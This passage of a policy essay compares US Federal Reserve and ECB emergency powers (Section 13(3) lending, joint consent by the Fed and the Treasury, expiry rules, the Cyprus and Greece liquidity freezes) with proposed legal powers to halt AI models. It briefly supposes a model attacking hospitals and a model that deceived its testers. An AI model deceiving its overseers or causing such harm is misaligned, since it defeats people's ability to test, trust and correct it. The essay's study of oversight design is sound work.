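The penalty rate is milder than the one in Bagehot's rule. Market rates rise sharply in a panic, so a rate well above the normal one can still be lower than any other a borrower could find. A higher rate would discourage firms from relying on the central bank, but it might also deter healthy firms that did not want to look desperate.

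The Federal Reserve refused a request that it seek a joint resolution of Congress before lending. It also explained that the rule would still allow it to repeat its 2008 facilities for primary dealers, money market funds, commercial paper and asset-backed securities, but not its loans for Bear Stearns and AIG.

Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the Fed's emergency lending rule but saw loopholes for "another back-door bailout", according to her office's *Fed's New Bailout Rule is a Step in the Right Direction* (2015). Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, was harsher. *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending* (Labonte and Murphy, 2016) reports that he thought the rule left "the door wide open" to more bailouts.

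### How fast the Federal Reserve moved in 2020 and 2023

The first big test of the new limits came when the COVID-19 pandemic hit financial markets in March 2020. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021), the Federal Reserve announced facilities for commercial paper and primary dealers on 17 March, one for money market funds on 18 March, and a new TALF and two facilities for corporate bonds on 23 March. That made six in seven days, whereas the six of 2008 took more than eight months. The comparison shows that the new limits did not prevent a fast response. It does not show that they made the response faster, because officials had the old designs to copy and the 2020 shock hit many markets at once.

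The Fed's more complicated lending facilities took weeks or months to start after they were announced, both before and after Congress changed the law. In 2020, the primary dealer facility opened after three days, but the commercial paper facility took 28 days to make its first purchase, compared with 20 in 2008. TALF took about three months in 2020 and between three and four months the first time.

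The collateral clause made a difference. In 2008 the Federal Reserve bought commercial paper, which is mostly unsecured, without any Treasury money to cover losses. In 2020 the Treasury provided $10 billion to absorb losses in the commercial paper facility, in place of collateral, and another $10 billion for the money market fund facility. The Treasury took this money from a fund that Congress had created to stabilise the dollar's exchange rate, and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation thinks the legality of doing so "was not straightforward". In the CARES Act of 27 March, Congress then appropriated at least $454 billion for further facilities.

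Even with that backing, little of the credit reached struggling businesses. The Main Street programme could buy up to $600 billion of loans to small and medium-sized firms but bought only $16.5 billion. Its terms were too strict for many of the borrowers who most needed it. Randal Quarles, a Federal Reserve vice-chair, told senators that the law allowed only loans that officials expected borrowers to repay. But the statute was probably only part of the reason for Main Street's small size. The Treasury also wanted its money back, and the first TALF, which predated Dodd-Frank, had peaked at $48 billion when officials had hoped for at least $200 billion. The bond-market facilities, by contrast, appear to have calmed investors largely by existing, before they had lent much.

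In March 2023 the Federal Reserve moved even faster. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March after depositors learned of losses on its bonds and rushed to withdraw. Two days later the Federal Reserve announced the Bank Term Funding Program under Section 13(3), with the Treasury's approval and up to $25 billion of Treasury money behind it. By Wednesday banks had borrowed nearly $12 billion. The programme lent for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities, which it valued at face value even when their market price was well below that. Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to value collateral but did not prescribe a method, and officials chose this generous one. The programme stopped making new loans on 11 March 2024.

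Neither episode tested the ban on single-firm rescues. No company like AIG was about to collapse in March 2020, and the firms that failed in March 2023 were banks, which the deposit insurer already knew how to wind up. Two days was fast enough for a facility open to every bank. No one yet knows whether the Orderly Liquidation Authority could deal with a failing insurer over a weekend.

### Proposals to tighten and to loosen the limits

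Several members of Congress wanted much stricter limits than Dodd-Frank's. Warren and Vitter introduced the Bailout Prevention Act in May 2015. The House version would have let a firm borrow only if the Federal Reserve and every other federal banking regulator with authority over the firm certified that it was solvent, according to LegiScan's summary, *US HB2625* (2015). The sponsors blamed bank lobbying for stalling the bill, according to American Banker. Bernanke also opposed it, while Jeffrey Lacker, who ran the Federal Reserve's Richmond bank, wanted to abolish emergency lending.

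The House passed a broader bill, H.R. 3189, in November 2015. It would have required nine of the twelve presidents of the regional reserve banks, as well as the five governors, to vote for any emergency loan. Regulators would have had to certify that each borrower was solvent, and a formula based on the yields of distressed companies' bonds would have set a minimum interest rate. Only financial firms could have borrowed. The House passed the same language again in June 2017, but it never became law.

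Three days before the 2015 vote, Yellen (2015) warned House leaders that the bill would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis". Her letter is mostly about other parts of the bill and does not explain which of the lending clauses would do the damage, but some of them plainly would have. Under the bill, officials in March 2020 would have needed fourteen votes instead of five, and solvency certificates from regulators for each borrower in the middle of a panic. Hensarling thought Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed" to restrain emergency lending. He was right that it left the Federal Reserve a great deal of discretion, as the face-value loans of 2023 showed. But he was wrong if he meant that it had changed nothing, because the Federal Reserve lost the power to rescue a firm like AIG by itself and came to depend on Treasury money for riskier facilities.

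The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a donation-funded research group whose members include finance executives, wants to loosen some of the rules for lending to non-banks. Under its 2021 proposal, the Treasury would first decide whether a planned facility carried significant credit risk. If it did not, the Federal Reserve could design and run the facility alone. Otherwise, the Treasury would take over and be responsible for any losses, and it could act in response to something less serious than a threat to the whole financial system. The proposal would tighten one rule, however, by barring the Federal Reserve from lending to non-financial companies.

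### Limits that fit the last emergency

Congress had already changed Section 13(3) once in response to a crisis. The original provision let the Federal Reserve accept only the kinds of collateral that banks pledged for ordinary loans. After the stock market crash of 1987, Congress worried that securities firms might need help but lack such collateral, so it dropped the requirement in 1991. Senator Christopher Dodd sponsored that amendment, which widened the discretion that the Federal Reserve used in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act, partly named after him, later narrowed that discretion.

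In both cases Congress was legislating for the crisis it had just seen. The 2008 crisis came from financial firms, so the House bills of 2015 and 2017 would have limited emergency loans to those firms and excluded state and local governments. Then the Covid-19 pandemic closed restaurants and strained city budgets. Less than three years after the second House vote, Congress used the CARES Act to direct the Treasury to seek Federal Reserve lending for businesses, states and municipalities. If the House bill had been in force, Congress would have had to undo its limits first.

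Long argues that Dodd-Frank's precautions may be only as good as future policymakers' ability to foresee the next crisis. Jerome Powell, then a Federal Reserve governor, made a similar case for discretion. Their argument applies most to the clauses about what the Federal Reserve may do, and for whom, because those clauses depend heavily on what caused the emergency. The five-vote requirement, the seven-day reporting deadline and the one-year limit do not, so they worked in much the same way for a pandemic as for a bank run.

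The same distinction applies to a law on emergency halts. A rule that two officials must sign an order, or that it lapses after a fixed number of days, would still apply if the next emergency came from a training run inside a company, before anyone outside had access. Rules about jailbreaks or foreigners' access to a model, which legislators might be tempted to write after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, would be of little use in that case.

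## Who must agree before an emergency power is used, and who can end its use?

Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has needed approval from both its own governors and the Treasury Secretary to open a facility under Section 13(3). This is joint consent, a rule that two separate officials or bodies must agree before anyone uses a power. It protects against one side's bad judgment as long as the other is willing to refuse. Both must also agree to keep a facility running past its end date, so either can end it then by refusing. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend five facilities in November 2020, over the Federal Reserve's public objection.

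### The governors' vote and the Secretary's approval

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven seats, which the President fills for 14-year terms with the Senate's agreement. A Section 13(3) facility needs five votes even if some seats are empty, so three governors can block a facility when the Board is full, and a single governor can block it when the Board has only five members.

Congress added two exceptions in a 2002 law on terrorism insurance. If fewer than five governors are in office, all of them must agree. If the others cannot reach an absent governor in time, as few as two can act. Every available governor must vote in favour and find that action is necessary to prevent serious harm to the economy or the financial system, and the loan must be repayable on demand. The Board relied on the second exception for the first Bear Stearns loan in March 2008, when it had five members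 and could not reach one of them.

Only the Federal Reserve's governors vote on emergency loans. The committee that sets interest rates also includes presidents of the regional reserve banks, whom the President does not appoint, but according to the St. Louis Fed, it deals only with monetary policy and has no say over these loans.

The second approval must come from the Treasury Secretary, whom the President can dismiss at any time. Congress made no exception for a Secretary who is hard to reach. Some AI bills contain a duty to consult, which is weaker than a requirement for approval because the first official can listen to the second and then act as planned.

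### What the Treasury gains by supplying money

Formally, the Treasury Secretary can only approve or refuse a facility. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that in a crisis the Secretary can effectively dictate its design, terms and duration, because the Federal Reserve is unlikely to abandon an urgent facility over one condition it dislikes. The Secretary's leverage probably depends on which side is in more of a hurry, since a Secretary who also fears a collapse has little to gain by holding out.

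The Treasury gains a second kind of influence when it supplies money to cover the Federal Reserve's losses. The primary dealer facility of 2020 needed only the Treasury's approval, because the dealers pledged good securities and still owed the money if the securities lost value. Many of the borrowers that Congress wanted to help later that spring, such as small businesses, had too little collateral, so the Federal Reserve could not lend to them unless the Treasury agreed to take the first losses. The Treasury committed up to $75 billion to a company that could buy $750 billion of corporate debt, and up to another $75 billion to the Main Street programme.

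Whoever bears the first losses has a reason to want strict terms. Mnuchin told reporters in April 2020 that if Congress had wanted him to lose all the money, it would have provided grants instead of loans. In one Main Street programme, a borrower's total debt could not exceed four times its 2019 earnings, and the bank that made the loan had to keep 5 per cent of it at its own risk. Congress had not asked for either condition, and the Committee could not tell whether the Treasury, the Federal Reserve or both had chosen them. The Committee considers this a defect of shared control, because outsiders don't know whom to hold responsible when a programme fails. Requiring a second party's consent can make after-the-fact review harder.

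Something similar could happen with an emergency halt if the second official also controlled a resource the overseer needed, such as the laboratory that tests models or a fund to compensate customers. That official could then shape an order without formally refusing it.

### When a second consent helps

Requiring a second official's signature before an overseer can order an emergency halt can reduce wrongful halts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the overseer mistakes 10 per cent of false alarms for emergencies and requests a halt each time, and that the second official wrongly approves 20 per cent of those requests. Only 2 per cent of false alarms (0.10 × 0.20) would then end in a wrongful halt. If the second official approved every request, the figure would stay at 10 per cent.

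Requiring the extra signature also blocks some needed halts. Suppose the overseer requests a halt in 95 per cent of real emergencies, and the second official agrees to 90 per cent of those requests. Then 85.5 per cent of needed halts go ahead (0.95 × 0.90), and the share missed rises from 5 per cent to 14.5 per cent.

| Who decides (invented figures) | False alarms that end in a halt | Real emergencies that end in a halt |
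|---|---|---|
| The overseer alone | 10% | 95% |
| The overseer and an official who judges separately | 2% | 85.5% |
| The overseer and an official who always agrees | 10% | 95% |

Whether to require a second official's agreement depends on how common false alarms are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. On these figures, the second official prevents 8 wrongful halts in every 100 false alarms and blocks 9.5 needed halts in every 100 real emergencies. If false alarms were ten times as common as real emergencies, the official would prevent 80 wrongful halts for every 9.5 needed halts blocked. Requiring agreement would then do more good than harm unless blocking a needed halt were more than about eight times as harmful as halting a model by mistake. It might well be if the model were attacking hospitals or power stations.

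The 20 per cent matters most. It measures how often the second official is wrong about cases that have already fooled the overseer, not how often the official is wrong in general. Two people tend to make the same mistake if they read the same test report or want to please the same boss. If the second official agreed to 70 per cent of the mistaken requests, 7 per cent of false alarms would end in a halt, and the rule would prevent far fewer mistaken halts while still taking time.

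Howard Lutnick alone signed the June 2026 order against Anthropic. A second signature from inside the Commerce Department would probably have added little scrutiny, because the export bureau and the testing body CAISI both belong to his department. An official in another department might have asked harder questions, but would still have answered to the same President.

An official whose agreement is required can also be too close to the developer. Someone who hoped to work for the company, or whose own department relied on its models, might refuse every request from the overseer. This would prevent halts in real emergencies as well as in false alarms.

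### Whether the Federal Reserve still has a separate will

In 2010, when Congress began requiring the Treasury Secretary's approval as well as the Federal Reserve Board's, the President could dismiss the Secretary at will but could remove Board members only "for cause". President Trump, the first president to try to remove a Board member, has been trying since August 2025. The outcome will affect how independent the two approvals remain of each other.

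On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance regulator accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor appointed by President Biden, of mortgage fraud. Trump announced five days later that he was firing her. Cook denied the allegation and sued, and lower courts let her stay in office while the case went on. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave those orders in place.

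The majority held that Trump should have told Cook what the evidence was and given her a chance to answer before he removed her. It also held that courts may review whether a president has cause, and that "cause" sets a "substantial threshold". Whether misconduct meets that threshold depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The justices worried that if any past misstep could be a pretext for dismissal, governors would consider that risk when they vote. They did not decide whether Trump can ultimately remove Cook.

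On the same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, as reported in AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. The majority justified the exception by treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, whose directors the President mostly did not control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

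The Court left open whether Congress could protect officials outside "the heartland of executive power" from being fired. An American overseer of AI might not qualify, because a power to order companies to stop what they are doing seems close to that heartland and has no obvious precedent from the 1790s. If Congress required two executive officials to sign an emergency halt, the President could probably fire either of them for refusing. The President would then control both signatures, as in the bottom row of the table. A judge could supply an approval that the President does not control, but getting it would take somewhat longer.

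The Federal Reserve has the legal protection, but the pressure on it has continued. While the Supreme Court was considering Cook's case, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the chairman, and subpoenaed the Federal Reserve. It ended the investigation in late April 2026, which helped clear the way for the Senate to confirm Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell. Powell has stayed on as a governor.

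In October, Trump opened a new inquiry into Cook, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Three administration officials, including his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, will report to him on whether there is cause to remove her. They first planned a closed hearing for 5 November, then moved it to 14 December, the date given in Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyer replied that she had "no legal obligation" to appear, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

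AP points out that Trump could gain a majority of his own appointees on the Board by replacing Cook. Four loyal governors could not open an emergency facility, since the law requires five votes, but they could block one, since that takes only three. The five-vote rule therefore protects better against a president who wants emergency loans for friends than against one who wants to deny them to opponents.

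But appointees do not always do what a president wants. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve under Warsh voted unanimously to raise interest rates for the first time in three years, although Trump wanted them cut to about 1 per cent. Il Foglio's *How Warsh demonstrated the Fed's independence from Trump* (2026) treats the vote as proof of independence. Before the vote, Robin Brooks's *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape* (2026) was less flattering about Warsh's tough speech on inflation in August. Brooks thought Warsh was mainly trying to hold down long-term borrowing costs, which the Treasury was also trying to do by buying back its own bonds.

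The rate rise is stronger evidence of the governors' independence than the speech, since it defied the President in public. But an emergency facility would be decided differently. The regional presidents, who took part in the rate decision, will have no vote on a facility, and the Federal Reserve needs the Treasury's approval for a facility but not for a rate rise. Krishna Guha, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times, believes Trump blames the rest of the Board for limiting Warsh's options. If so, the rate vote also gave Trump a reason to go after Cook again.

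### The dispute of November 2020

Mnuchin and Powell disagreed openly about Section 13(3) in the last weeks of Trump's first term. Section 4029 of the CARES Act had set 31 December 2020 as the end date for new loans and investments using the money Congress gave the Treasury to back Federal Reserve lending.

Five facilities relied on it. Two bought corporate bonds, one lent to states and cities, and the other two were TALF and the Main Street programme. All five were due to close at the end of the year unless the Federal Reserve and the Treasury renewed them. Powell had said publicly that the facilities should go away at the right time, but he added, "I don’t think that time is yet or very soon".

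Mnuchin wrote to Powell on 19 November, about two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. He said he had personally helped draft the relevant part of the CARES Act and believed that Congress wanted the authority for new loans to expire on 31 December. The U.S. Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities* (2020) also requests a 90-day extension for four facilities that did not use CARES Act money, which were those for commercial paper, primary dealers, money market funds and the financing of banks' loans to small firms. Mnuchin also asked the Federal Reserve to return the unused funds, so that Congress could spend $455 billion on something else. That sum included $26 billion that the Treasury had set aside for direct loans and never lent.

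The Federal Reserve objected the same day, saying it would prefer to keep all the facilities because of their "important role as a backstop for our still-strained and vulnerable economy". Such disagreements are usually private, and Bloomberg News' *Mnuchin asks Fed to return unused stimulus funds to Treasury* focused on the public split.

The Federal Reserve gave way within a day. In *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, Powell (2020) agreed to work out how to return the unused money. He wrote that the CARES Act gave the Secretary "sole authority" over the investments, and that Mnuchin had "indicated" that this authority did not permit new loans after December. Powell was careful to attribute this legal opinion to Mnuchin and did not say that he agreed with it. The Bond Buyer's *Fed to return lending backstop funds to Treasury as requested*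 described the letter as an attempt to calm the quarrel.

Mnuchin's two demands had different legal support. He could close the facilities without relying on Section 4029, because the Federal Reserve needed his approval to renew them. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation suggests that the power to approve a facility also includes the power to end it at any time. The 2020 dispute did not test this view, because the facilities had already reached their end date.

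The Treasury Secretary's claim to the money was weaker. The CARES Act stopped the use of "remaining funds" after 31 December. The Committee thinks this phrase most naturally means money the Treasury had never invested, so funds already in the facilities did not have to be returned. The Treasury had invested only $102.5 billion by the time the facilities closed, so less than a quarter of the $455 billion was in doubt. Powell could have kept that part and disputed its return. He could have used it to cover losses, but he would have had no permission to make new loans with it until a new Secretary took office.

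In the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 27 December 2020, Congress then barred the five facilities from making new loans or purchases after the end of the year, except that Main Street could finish certain purchases until 8 January. Without this ban, the next Secretary could have approved reopening the facilities, though they would not have had the money already returned.

Congress also restricted the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury had drawn on in March 2020. Both November letters had mentioned the fund as a source of backing for future facilities, and Mnuchin had offered it specifically as a way to bring back the ones he was closing. Five weeks later, Congress prohibited the Treasury from using the fund to back any facility "that is the same as" one of the five, except TALF. The wording still allowed it to back facilities that were similar but not the same, and the fund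 still held about $95 billion. In March 2023 the Treasury used the fund to back the Bank Term Funding Program, which did not resemble any of the five.

### Who was right about closing the facilities

The strongest fact in Mnuchin's favour was that little had been borrowed. ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Seeks to Wind Down Emergency Credit Facilities* (2020) put the lending at $25 billion when he wrote, out of a capacity of about $2 trillion. The Committee later put the facilities' peak holdings at $40.5 billion, or about 2 per cent of that capacity. Some borrowers may have rushed to borrow before the deadline. Mnuchin could also argue that Congress had set the date and that the money was Congress's to spend. At a later hearing on the facilities, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-412*, the committee's chairman opened by agreeing with him that they had succeeded.

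The Federal Reserve's supporters could reply that low use was a poor reason for Mnuchin to close facilities, since the bond facilities appear to have calmed investors mostly by existing. Axios' *Emergency Fed lending programs to expire under Mnuchin* (2020) reported fears that the closures would hurt a fragile economy and make similar help harder to revive under a new Congress.

This reply is stronger for some facilities than for others. Small and medium-sized businesses do not sell bonds, so Main Street could help them only by lending, and it lent little while their access to credit was getting worse. The Federal Reserve could have argued for loosening the programme's terms, but keeping it open unchanged would not have done much for these firms. The bond facilities had largely achieved their purpose by November, and their remaining value was as protection against a second panic.

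No second panic followed the closures, and the extra interest that investors demanded on corporate bonds over government bonds kept falling into 2021. That counts somewhat in Mnuchin's favour, but encouraging vaccine trial results had arrived earlier in November, and Congress passed a large relief package in December. Investors may also have expected the incoming administration to restore support if they needed it. This calm does not show what would have happened if trouble had returned in January.

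Mnuchin had the better argument for closing the facilities by the date Congress had chosen, but a poor one for taking back money that a successor might need at short notice and that would have cost little to leave in place. He thought a future need was "unlikely" and turned out to be right, but a lender of last resort needs to have money available for unlikely events.

The dispute shows that when two parties must consent, the second can be a real check even when the first is publicly united. Congress required the Treasury's approval in Dodd-Frank because it feared the Federal Reserve would lend too much, but probably did not expect the Secretary to use that power, as happened in 2020, to end lending the Federal Reserve wanted to continue.

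### Three ways to end an emergency power

A fixed expiry date ends a power even if nobody has the courage or the votes to end it. How much it restrains officials depends on who can move the date. The Congressional Research Service found that in 2008 the Federal Reserve often announced end dates for its new facilities and then typically revised them as circumstances changed. In 2020 officials planned to close TALF and the corporate bond facilities at the end of September, then extended them to December. The December date held because it was in a statute and the Treasury did not try to get around it. But Congress had picked that date in March, when nobody could know how long the pandemic would last, and it fell in the middle of a severe winter wave of infections.

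Renewal by both consenting parties is more flexible, because they can review the facts when the expiry date arrives. It often goes smoothly. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury extended the four facilities in Mnuchin's letter, and in March 2021 they extended the one for small-business loans again, until 30 June, after community lenders asked them to. But either party can refuse for reasons that have little to do with the emergency, and if one person controls both, renewal becomes a formality.

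In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about the powers governments claim after terrorist attacks, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring increasingly large legislative majorities to extend an emergency. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months by a simple majority. Another two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the next two 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution already had a milder version, in which the first extension takes a simple majority and later ones take 60 per cent.

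Ackerman worried that people get used to emergency powers and that a governing party with a stable majority could renew them forever. Under his rule, the government needs more and more of its opponents' votes to renew them. In a chamber of 100 members, 21 could end the emergency after about half a year. He expected this to restrain governments from the start, because they would know they would soon need their critics' votes.

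| Way of ending the power | What it takes to continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | A new decision, or a new law if the date is in a statute | The date is a guess |
| Renewal by both parties | Agreement between the same two authorities | Either can end it for unrelated reasons, and one person may control both |
| Ackerman's rising majorities | A legislative vote every few months, with a higher threshold each time | A small minority can end it while the danger continues |

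Ackerman's rule would have changed little in 2020. By November the CARES Act facilities would have been about eight months old and would have needed the votes of 80 per cent of both houses to stay open. Because the chairman of the Senate committee sided with Mnuchin, the facilities would almost certainly have closed, perhaps some months earlier than they did.

The three methods carry different risks when the power is an emergency halt. A company may switch a dangerous model back on if a halt lapses too early, whereas the early lapse of a lending facility means the government stops helping someone. An overseer with an honest case could lose the second official's support because of lobbying or a change of government, and the model would return unfixed. This risk is a reason to make the first period long enough for a proper investigation and to let the overseer ask for renewal well before the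 last day. A halt should still have an expiry date, because otherwise a company whose model turned out to be safe would have to wait until the officials who had stopped it admitted their mistake.

The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. With a seven-day limit, Commerce would have had to renew it twice and, if the law required reasons, explain each time why the danger remained. Under Ackerman's timetable, Congress would probably have voted on it once. His higher thresholds would matter only for a much longer stop, such as a training halt while researchers worked out why a model had deceived its testers. If the halt lasted more than half a year, a fifth of either chamber could let the training resume, unless Congress had already passed an ordinary law to deal with the problem.

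## Can an emergency power be used to force a government's hand?

An authority that can end or renew an emergency measure can also ask for something in return. Critics have accused the European Central Bank (ECB) of doing this in Cyprus in 2013 and in Greece in 2015. Both times, local banks were surviving on emergency loans, and the ECB announced a limit on those loans while the government was negotiating a rescue.

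### How Emergency Liquidity Assistance works

Each euro country still has its own central bank. If a commercial bank there runs short of cash and has no collateral left that the ECB accepts for ordinary loans, the national central bank can lend to it. This is called Emergency Liquidity Assistance (ELA), and the national central bank bears any loss.

Under Article 14.4 of the ECB's Statute, its Governing Council can forbid ELA that interferes with the work of the euro area's central banks, but only by two thirds of the votes cast. The Council had 23 members in March 2013, according to Reuters' *How ECB's Emergency Liquidity Assistance works* (2013), so a ban would have taken 16 votes if everyone voted. This power resembles an emergency halt more closely than Section 13(3) lending does, because the ECB uses it to stop what another institution is doing.

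The current rules are in the ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024):

- A national central bank must tell the ECB before it lends more than €500 million to one bank or banking group. Above €2 billion, the ECB's Executive Board decides whether the Governing Council should consider the loan. The national central bank can go ahead unless the Council forbids it within 24 hours of being told.
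- The Council can agree in advance not to object to lending up to a ceiling for a short period.
- Lending to insolvent banks is forbidden, because EU law bars central banks from financing governments, and rescuing an insolvent bank is a government's job.
- A bank counts as solvent if it meets four minimum capital ratios. A bank that falls short can still qualify if there is a "credible prospect of recapitalisation" within 24 weeks, and the Council can extend that period.

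In a crisis, the government is often the only investor willing to put new capital into a weak bank. The bank's solvency can then depend on what the government agrees to do, and the government may need a loan from abroad to do it.

### Cyprus, March 2013

In early 2012 Greece made its private lenders accept large losses on its bonds. Cypriot banks lost more than €4 billion, about a quarter of Cyprus's annual output, according to *K. Chrysostomides & Co. and Others v Council and Others* (2018), the General Court of the European Union's judgment in a later lawsuit by depositors and shareholders. Laiki, one of the country's two largest banks, had been asking for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) since October 2011 (Central Bank of Cyprus, *Rescue Programme for Laiki Bank* (2013)). By July 2012 it had received €9.6 billion.

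Cyprus asked the other euro countries for a rescue in June 2012. The European Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the ECB negotiated the terms with Cyprus. The talks reached a critical point in March 2013.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March | Euro-area finance ministers welcome a deal that includes a levy on Cypriot bank deposits |
| 18 March | Cyprus announces a two-day closure of its banks, which it later extends to 28 March |
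| 19 March | The Cypriot parliament rejects the levy |
| 21 March | The ECB announces that ELA will stay at its current level only until 25 March |
| 22 March | Parliament passes a law that lets the authorities impose losses on a failing bank's owners and large depositors |
| 25 March | Cyprus and the finance ministers agree on a new deal, and the ECB decides not to object to further ELA |
| 29 March | Decrees restructuring the two largest banks take effect |

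In a two-sentence announcement on 21 March, the ECB said that after Monday 25 March, ELA "could only be considered" if an EU and IMF programme was in place that would make the banks solvent (ECB, *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, 2013). Laiki then owed €9.5 billion in ELA and Bank of Cyprus owed €1.9 billion. Neither could realistically have repaid its loans in four days.

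The settlement protected deposits up to €100,000, but large depositors bore much of the cost. At Laiki, larger deposits stayed in a company that was to be wound up. Bank of Cyprus converted 37.5 per cent of each uninsured deposit into its own shares in March and another 10 per cent in July. A customer with €300,000 there had €200,000 uninsured, of which €95,000 became shares in a damaged bank. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, a Yale University case study, Bank of Cyprus also took over Laiki's ELA debt, which brought its total to €11.4 billion in April 2013, and had repaid the central bank in full by January 2017.

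### Was the ECB only applying its rules in Cyprus?

The ECB argued that it could not let a national central bank fund insolvent banks. It did not supervise banks in 2013, so it relied on the Central Bank of Cyprus to judge their solvency, and that judgment depended heavily on the prospect of a rescue programme. The Cypriot central bank likewise explained that the two banks had stopped counting as solvent for ELA when parliament rejected the first deal, according to Financial Mirror's *ELA plays stabilizing role and prevents disorderly default of the state* (2013). The rescue agreement that Cyprus signed in April also recorded that both banks had been insolvent.

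Critics say the ECB used a technical rule to impose a political choice. The depositors who sued argued that Cyprus had no real discretion once the ECB had threatened to call in the loans. The ECB had tolerated the same loans for months, so they called its change of mind arbitrary. They also cited a 2014 press report on the minutes of Governing Council meetings. According to the report, ECB officials had repeatedly said they would cut Laiki off if Cyprus made no progress towards a rescue programme.

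The rule explains why ELA could not continue indefinitely without a rescue. It does not fully explain the timing, since Laiki had long been in dire condition. The ECB's best answer is that parliament had rejected the expected rescue only two days earlier. But the ECB was setting a deadline for rescue negotiations in which it was also taking part.

The deadline pushed Cyprus into a deal but did not fix all the terms. Parliament's refusal spared small depositors the levy, and in the end they lost nothing. The depositors who sued also cited another press report, which claimed that a member of the ECB's Executive Board had threatened to withdraw ELA at the finance ministers' meeting of 15 and 16 March. The court thought that the remarks, if he made them, related at most to the levy. That helped the ECB in court, because the levy never became law and the depositors were suing over other measures.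 A threat tied to the levy would still count against the ECB as a matter of fairness, because an official would have been using emergency loans to press for a particular tax.

### Greece, February to July 2015

The ECB used to let Greek banks borrow against their government's bonds, even though the bonds' credit ratings were below its usual minimum, because Greece was in a rescue programme. On 4 February 2015, ten days after Greeks elected a government that had promised to renegotiate that programme, the ECB withdrew this exception, effective 11 February. It said it could no longer assume that the programme's review would succeed. The banks then came to depend on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), and the ECB's Governing Council raised the ELA ceiling repeatedly during the spring as depositors withdrew their savings.

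The talks broke down in late June, and the government called a referendum on the lenders' terms. On Sunday 28 June the Council kept the ceiling at the level it had set two days before. It gave no amount in euros and said only that it "stands ready to reconsider its decision" (ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015)).

Even an unchanged ceiling squeezed the banks because withdrawals were rising, as the Greek broadcaster Skai (2015) noted the same day. Depositors were still queuing for their money, and a bank that has borrowed up to its ceiling can pay out only the cash it has left. The government closed the banks from Monday 29 June and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day.

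Voters rejected the lenders' terms on 5 July. The next day the Council again left the ceiling unchanged, but it changed the haircuts, the deductions a central bank makes from collateral's value in case its price falls. It explained that ELA required sufficient collateral and that the Greek state's finances affected the assets the banks pledged (ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015)). The government accepted a new rescue programme on 13 July, and parliament passed the first measures two days later. On 16 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, announced that the Council had raised the ceiling by €900 million for a week. The banks reopened on 20 July.

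Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek finance minister until July 2015, later called the ECB's freeze illegitimate and said it was meant to make Athens give in, according to Reuters' *EU court shields ECB from disclosing key document in Greek crisis* (2019). MERA25, a political party linked to his movement, claimed in *The European Union Court rules in favour of the ECB* that the ECB "forced Greece’s banks to close" to intimidate the government.

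The timing fits this reading, because the ceiling stayed the same while Athens resisted and rose when it gave in. It also fits the ECB's account, because the banks' collateral was worth more once a rescue programme made the Greek state less likely to default. The ECB had no neutral option. Raising the ceiling would have helped the government hold out, at the Bank of Greece's risk, and cutting off ELA would have brought the banks down within days. The Council took a middle course and froze the ceiling. Even so, the government accepted terms that voters had just rejected, and the closed banks were surely one reason, along with debts that Greece could not otherwise pay.

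### What the courts and the ECB did afterwards

Cypriot depositors sued for compensation in the EU's courts. In *Ledra Advertising*, individual losses ranged from €480,000 to €1.6 million, according to *The end of impunity*, a scholarly note on the case. A lower court dismissed the claims in 2014, partly because the Commission and the ECB had been acting for the euro countries' rescue fund, which is not an EU institution.

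In September 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed with that reasoning. It held that people can sue the Commission and the ECB for damages even over work they do for the fund, and that EU institutions must respect fundamental rights in that work (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms the dismissal of the actions for annulment* (2016)). The depositors still lost their case. The judges thought the losses were a proportionate way to protect the euro area's banking system, because depositors would have faced losses anyway if the two banks had failed.

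That comparison treats the banks' failure as the alternative to the settlement, but the failure was imminent partly because the ECB had set a deadline. If the banks were insolvent, more ELA would only have delayed the losses and perhaps increased them, so the result may well be right. But a court will find almost any settlement reasonable if it compares it with the disaster the government was trying to avoid.

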